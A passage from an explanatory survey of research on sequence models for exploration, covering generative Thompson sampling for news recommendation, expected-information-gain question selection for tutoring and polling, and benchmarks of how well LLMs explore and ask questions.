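- the agent knows the distribution of user features.

The experiments went further than the last assumption by giving the algorithm every user's features in advance. Each test had 10 actions and 500 users, and results were averages over 500 tasks. In one setting, a logistic formula generated all the data. The other setting used real headlines, 20,000 of them for training, but a formula generated the responses in place of real clicks, using the user's features and automatic ratings of the headline's sentiment and formality.

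The generative method had clearly lower regret than every alternative in both settings. LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling were at a disadvantage because they did not use the prior information. Three other methods used the same sequence model without generating sequences: one always chose the action with the highest predicted reward, one did so 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random, and one chose actions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher predicted rewards. These three are a better test of generation because they had the same predictions as the generative method.

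Models trained on more data tended to have both lower loss and lower regret, as the theorem suggests. Using a tree-based policy instead of a logistic one made the benchmark, which uses complete data, much better, but improved the algorithm only moderately.

### The cost of generation and ways to avoid it

With 10 articles and 500 generated responses each, TSAR makes 5,000 predictions to choose one article, or 5 million for 1,000 readers. The rows can run in parallel, but the responses within a row must be generated one at a time. The contextual version also fits a new policy for every user. This is manageable with the small networks in these experiments, but would take a lot of compute with a large language model.

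Cai and colleagues found that generating 500 responses did about as well as completing the whole table. Longer sequences reduced regret up to a point, after which the benefit was negligible. Stopping at a fixed length leaves some noise in the averages. If two articles had known click rates of 0.60 and 0.58, averages of 500 responses would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. These errors do little harm because they happen only between articles that are nearly as good as each other.

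The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained to predict the best action from the history so far. It makes one prediction per decision and doesn't generate outcomes. A model that predicts perfectly gives each action its probability of being the best, so sampling an action from its prediction is Thompson sampling.

Cai and colleagues compared TSAR with their own version of this approach on synthetic data, using nearly the same network for both. With 2,500 actions in the training data, the two performed similarly. When they cut the training data to as few as 25 actions, TSAR did much better. They suggest this is because knowing which action is best provides less information than knowing the rewards, which also show how much better it is. They propose combining the two approaches by using the sequence model as a simulator to train a policy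 that chooses actions without generating outcomes.

Another alternative uses TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. Tan and colleagues applied it to exploration in 2026. According to Cai and colleagues, Tan's method measures uncertainty by applying a central limit theorem to subsamples of the data instead of generating missing outcomes.

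## Choosing which question to ask a person

The news site learns about an article by repeatedly observing whether readers click. A tutor who meets a new student has hundreds of different questions to choose from and time for only a few. Wang and colleagues apply the missing-data view to this problem. They train a language model to predict the student's answers, instead of putting a probability distribution over the student's skills, and then ask the questions whose answers should make the model's other predictions more certain. The same approach could work for a patient's health or a voter's opinions. Unlike in a bandit problem, there is no reward to earn, so the only aim is to learn about the person.

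### Training on past people's answers

As with the news articles, training reduces the model's log loss on past sequences. Each sequence here is one person's questions and answers, written as one long text in random order. Only the answers count towards the loss, because the system will choose the questions itself.

The shuffling assumes that the order of earlier questions does not affect the next answer. It also trains the model to predict from many sets of earlier questions, because each new person will get a different set.

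### Expected information gain

To compare questions, Wang and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the possible answers. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. An answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has an entropy of 0.

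The tutor first decides which answers matter, such as those to five target questions. Call these Z. The expected information gain of a question x is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy of Z:

gain(x) = H(Z | answers so far) − average over replies y of H(Z | answers so far, x, y)

Nobody knows the reply in advance, so the model simulates possible replies. The system adds each one to the context, recomputes the entropy of Z, and averages the results.

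Suppose a student has mastered decimals with probability 1/2, and the tutor can ask one of two questions. Question A is so badly worded that every student answers at random and half get it right. Students who have mastered decimals answer question B correctly with probability 0.9, and the rest do so with probability 0.1. The tutor wants to predict the student's answer to another question, which has the same probabilities as B.

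The replies to A and B are equally unpredictable, at 1 bit each, so a tutor who picked the question with the least predictable reply would have no reason to prefer B. But a correct reply to B raises the probability of mastery to 0.9. The probability of a correct answer to the target then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.68 bits. A wrong reply to B lowers the probability of a correct answer to the target to 0.18, which has the same entropy. B therefore has an expected gain of 0.32 bits, and A has none.

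A tutor who knew for certain whether the student had mastered decimals would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the target, because of slips and lucky guesses. This noise appears in both terms of the formula and cancels, so the gain reflects only epistemic uncertainty.

### One question at a time, or several ahead

The simplest rule, called greedy selection, is to ask the question with the largest expected gain, record the real answer, and repeat. In the example, a second question like B would reduce the expected entropy of the target from 0.68 to 0.59 bits, a gain of only 0.09. If returns always diminish in this way, a property called submodularity, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the gain of the best set of questions.

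Wang and colleagues assume this property, and their evidence for it is how prediction error falls as more questions are asked. But average curves can't rule out exceptions. Suppose a person has two independent traits, each equally likely to be present or absent, and the target answer is "yes" exactly when the two match. Asking about either trait alone has zero gain, but asking about both determines the target answer. The 63% also refers to gains calculated under the model's own probabilities. A separate bound covers real answers, and it weakens as the model's distribution moves away from the true one.

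The look-ahead rule is a simple form of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. It takes the most promising questions, simulates several conversations after each, and chooses the one with the highest average gain over the whole conversation. This can find questions that become useful only after a follow-up, but it takes more computation.

### Three experiments

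Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, separately on three datasets:

- **Twenty questions:** 800 objects, each with answers to 1,200 questions, such as whether it is edible. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers.
- **Opinion polling:** survey respondents' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice political questions, from a dataset called OpinionQA.
- **Student assessment:** students' answers to 938 multiple-choice maths questions on the tutoring platform Eedi.

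Each of 10,000 trials paired a person or object that was not in the training data with 20 candidate questions and 5 target questions. The score was the share of target answers that the model predicted correctly. Even in the game of twenty questions, the model had to predict answers about the object rather than name it.

There were two baselines. One used the original Llama model with randomly chosen questions. The other, in-context tuning, trained the model to predict an answer from a set of examples and chose the questions worded most like the targets.

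After four questions, the method correctly predicted 60% of the target answers in opinion polling, compared with 50% for in-context tuning and 41% for the original model. In student assessment, the figures were 68%, 63% and 60%. In the game Twenty Questions, the method reached 74%, but only 61% when it started from the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and 52% from GPT-2. The number of targets made little difference. Increasing the pool from 10 to 25 candidate questions raised accuracy in opinion polling from 59.3% to 60.7%.

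The model's confidence also closely matched its accuracy on all three datasets, and both rose as it received more answers.

These comparisons don't show how much the choice of questions contributed, because the baselines also differed in training. Wang and colleagues therefore compared greedy, look-ahead and random selection using the same trained model. Look-ahead always beat greedy selection, which always beat random selection. For unusual target answers, which fewer than 30% of people gave, the percentage gain over random selection was five times the gain across all targets in opinion polling, and more than ten times on the other two datasets.

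That ratio partly reflects a low starting point, since a model with no information about a person will usually predict the common answer and get the unusual ones wrong. But individual questions matter most when a person's answers are unusual, such as when a student struggles with something most others find easy.

In the game of twenty questions, choosing questions by expected information gain clearly helped only with the fully trained model. It made almost no difference with in-context tuning, and with the original Llama model it reduced accuracy on unusual answers by almost 15% compared with random questions. When a model's probabilities are poor, choosing questions this way can be worse than choosing them at random.

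### What recorded answers leave untested

In these experiments, the system looked up answers already in the data instead of questioning a live person. It chose questions from a fixed pool, so the results don't cover a model that writes its own. Each student's record also contains only the questions that student had already received.

The experiments also could not test the assumption about order, because a recorded answer stays the same whether the system asks for it first or last. In practice, one survey question can influence the answer to the next, and a student may learn or get tired during a test.

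### Language models that are only prompted

Early attempts to skip the training and simply ask a capable model to explore had poor results. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested models on simple bandit problems, with the instructions and all past results in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that hinted at exploring, summarised each action's average reward, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

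*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that LLMs could pick the best action from past data in small problems but did worse in moderately large ones. They were more useful for narrowing a very large set of possible actions to a few candidates for a standard bandit algorithm to explore. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes two other findings from 2025. Nie and colleagues improved LLMs' exploration through fine-tuning and support from explicit algorithms. Arumugam and Griffiths had an LLM carry out a posterior-sampling algorithm, a relative of Thompson sampling, and found this much more effective than prompting alone.

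Later models still tend to settle on one option too early. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two options that were equally likely to give a reward. Under settings that made their output nearly deterministic, they switched after an unrewarded choice only 3% to 9% of the time. Human participants divided their choices about evenly.

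The names of the options can matter more than the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave three options either helpful or misleading names. In the abstract version of the task, Qwen3-32B's normalised regret after nine turns was 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which usually tried all three options, regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. This resembles the earlier example of the site that never shows a good article because the headline suggests the wrong click rate.

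Intending to explore is not enough either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they intended to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their choices were. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test on unfamiliar games, people varied their strategies more across attempts, while AI agents more often reused what had worked before.

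Models have similar difficulties with asking questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models problems with missing facts that the models could ask for. In the logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only modestly.

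Huang and colleagues also used expected information gain to score the questions that models asked in a game of twenty questions. Higher gains were generally associated with more correct final answers. But models with similar gains differed considerably in accuracy, and some failed to work out the answer from a completed conversation when stronger models could. Choosing good questions and using the replies are therefore partly separate abilities.

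*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could propose informative questions about world events. For each of 293 prediction-market questions, such as whether a recession will occur, a model had to propose an intermediate question that would be settled within a 30-day window. The score measured how far the market's probability moved around the time the answer became known, which on average equals the information gain. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and weaker models did not clearly beat it. Across the eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, so the stronger models released since may do better.

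### Choosing whom to ask

A pollster has to decide whom to contact as well as what to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, extend the method to this problem. Zollo and Zemel are among the authors, but Namkoong is not. Each round has three steps:

1. A language model, trained in the same way as before, computes each question's expected information gain for every person in the group. The system picks the question with the largest total.
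2. A second network groups people by their demographics and earlier answers. The system puts the question to the person at the centre of each group.
3. The second network predicts everyone else's reply, and the system adds these predictions to their records.

Ding and colleagues trained the models on respondents from the southern United States and tested them on respondents from the West. On a national election survey, with a tenth of the people answering in each round, their method's accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than the best baseline's after one question, and 12.6% higher after four. Filling in the missing replies contributed more than choosing the questions, but the benefit was inconsistent when the language model filled them in without the second network.

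Looking several questions ahead made little difference here, unlike in the earlier results. With a tenth of the people answering, overall accuracy was 48.5% with look-ahead and 48.8% without it, though look-ahead did slightly better on the people who were hardest to predict.

This work keeps the missing-data view and cites de Finetti for it, but its system fills in each missing reply once and then treats it as real, whereas the original method discards the filled-in replies after each pass. Later steps therefore count a guess as evidence, which can make the model too confident.

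### Returning to latent types

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) takes a different approach. DAPLab, a Columbia University research lab, lists both this and Ding and colleagues' paper in the main programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The system starts with 2,058 personas, each based on a real American's answers to more than 500 questions. For each persona, GPT-5-mini estimates the probability of every possible answer to every survey question. The system treats a new respondent as one of these personas, without knowing which, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each persona after every answer.

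The persona is a latent parameter, so this method returns to the classical approach. Wang, Wu and Zeevi contrast their explicit personas with the earlier method's reliance on a sequence model. The target is still a set of unseen answers, and the system still chooses questions by how much it expects them to reduce the entropy of those answers. Updating is exact, so the martingale property holds automatically, and the system can use a new question before anyone has answered it. The disadvantage is that the method assumes answers are independent once the persona is known.

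They tested the method on 17,692 people from an international survey of values, with 86 available questions and 5 targets. The table shows the average log loss on the targets, where lower is better:

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Same optimised list for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
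| Random selection | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 0.998 |

Greedy selection was best for the first ten questions, but the fixed list was better at fifteen and twenty. Twenty well-chosen questions gave better predictions than all 86. Wang, Wu and Zeevi argue that greedy selection fell behind because the personas don't match real people exactly, so it can settle on the wrong personas early and then choose questions that refine the mistake. Their results on simulated people drawn from the personas support this, since greedy selection stayed ahead there until every question had been asked.

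The same problem could affect a trained language model with inaccurate probabilities. The 2025 experiments compared greedy selection with random and similarity-based selection, but not with an optimised list of questions given to everyone, so they don't show whether adapting the questions to each person was better.

*VISTA* (October 2026) also uses a latent parameter. It represents each person's values as a list of numbers with a normal distribution, and chooses the survey questions expected to provide the most information about the target answers. Unlike the other methods, which ask a set number of questions, it ends the survey when the best remaining question would provide less than a chosen fraction of the information that the best question offered at the start.
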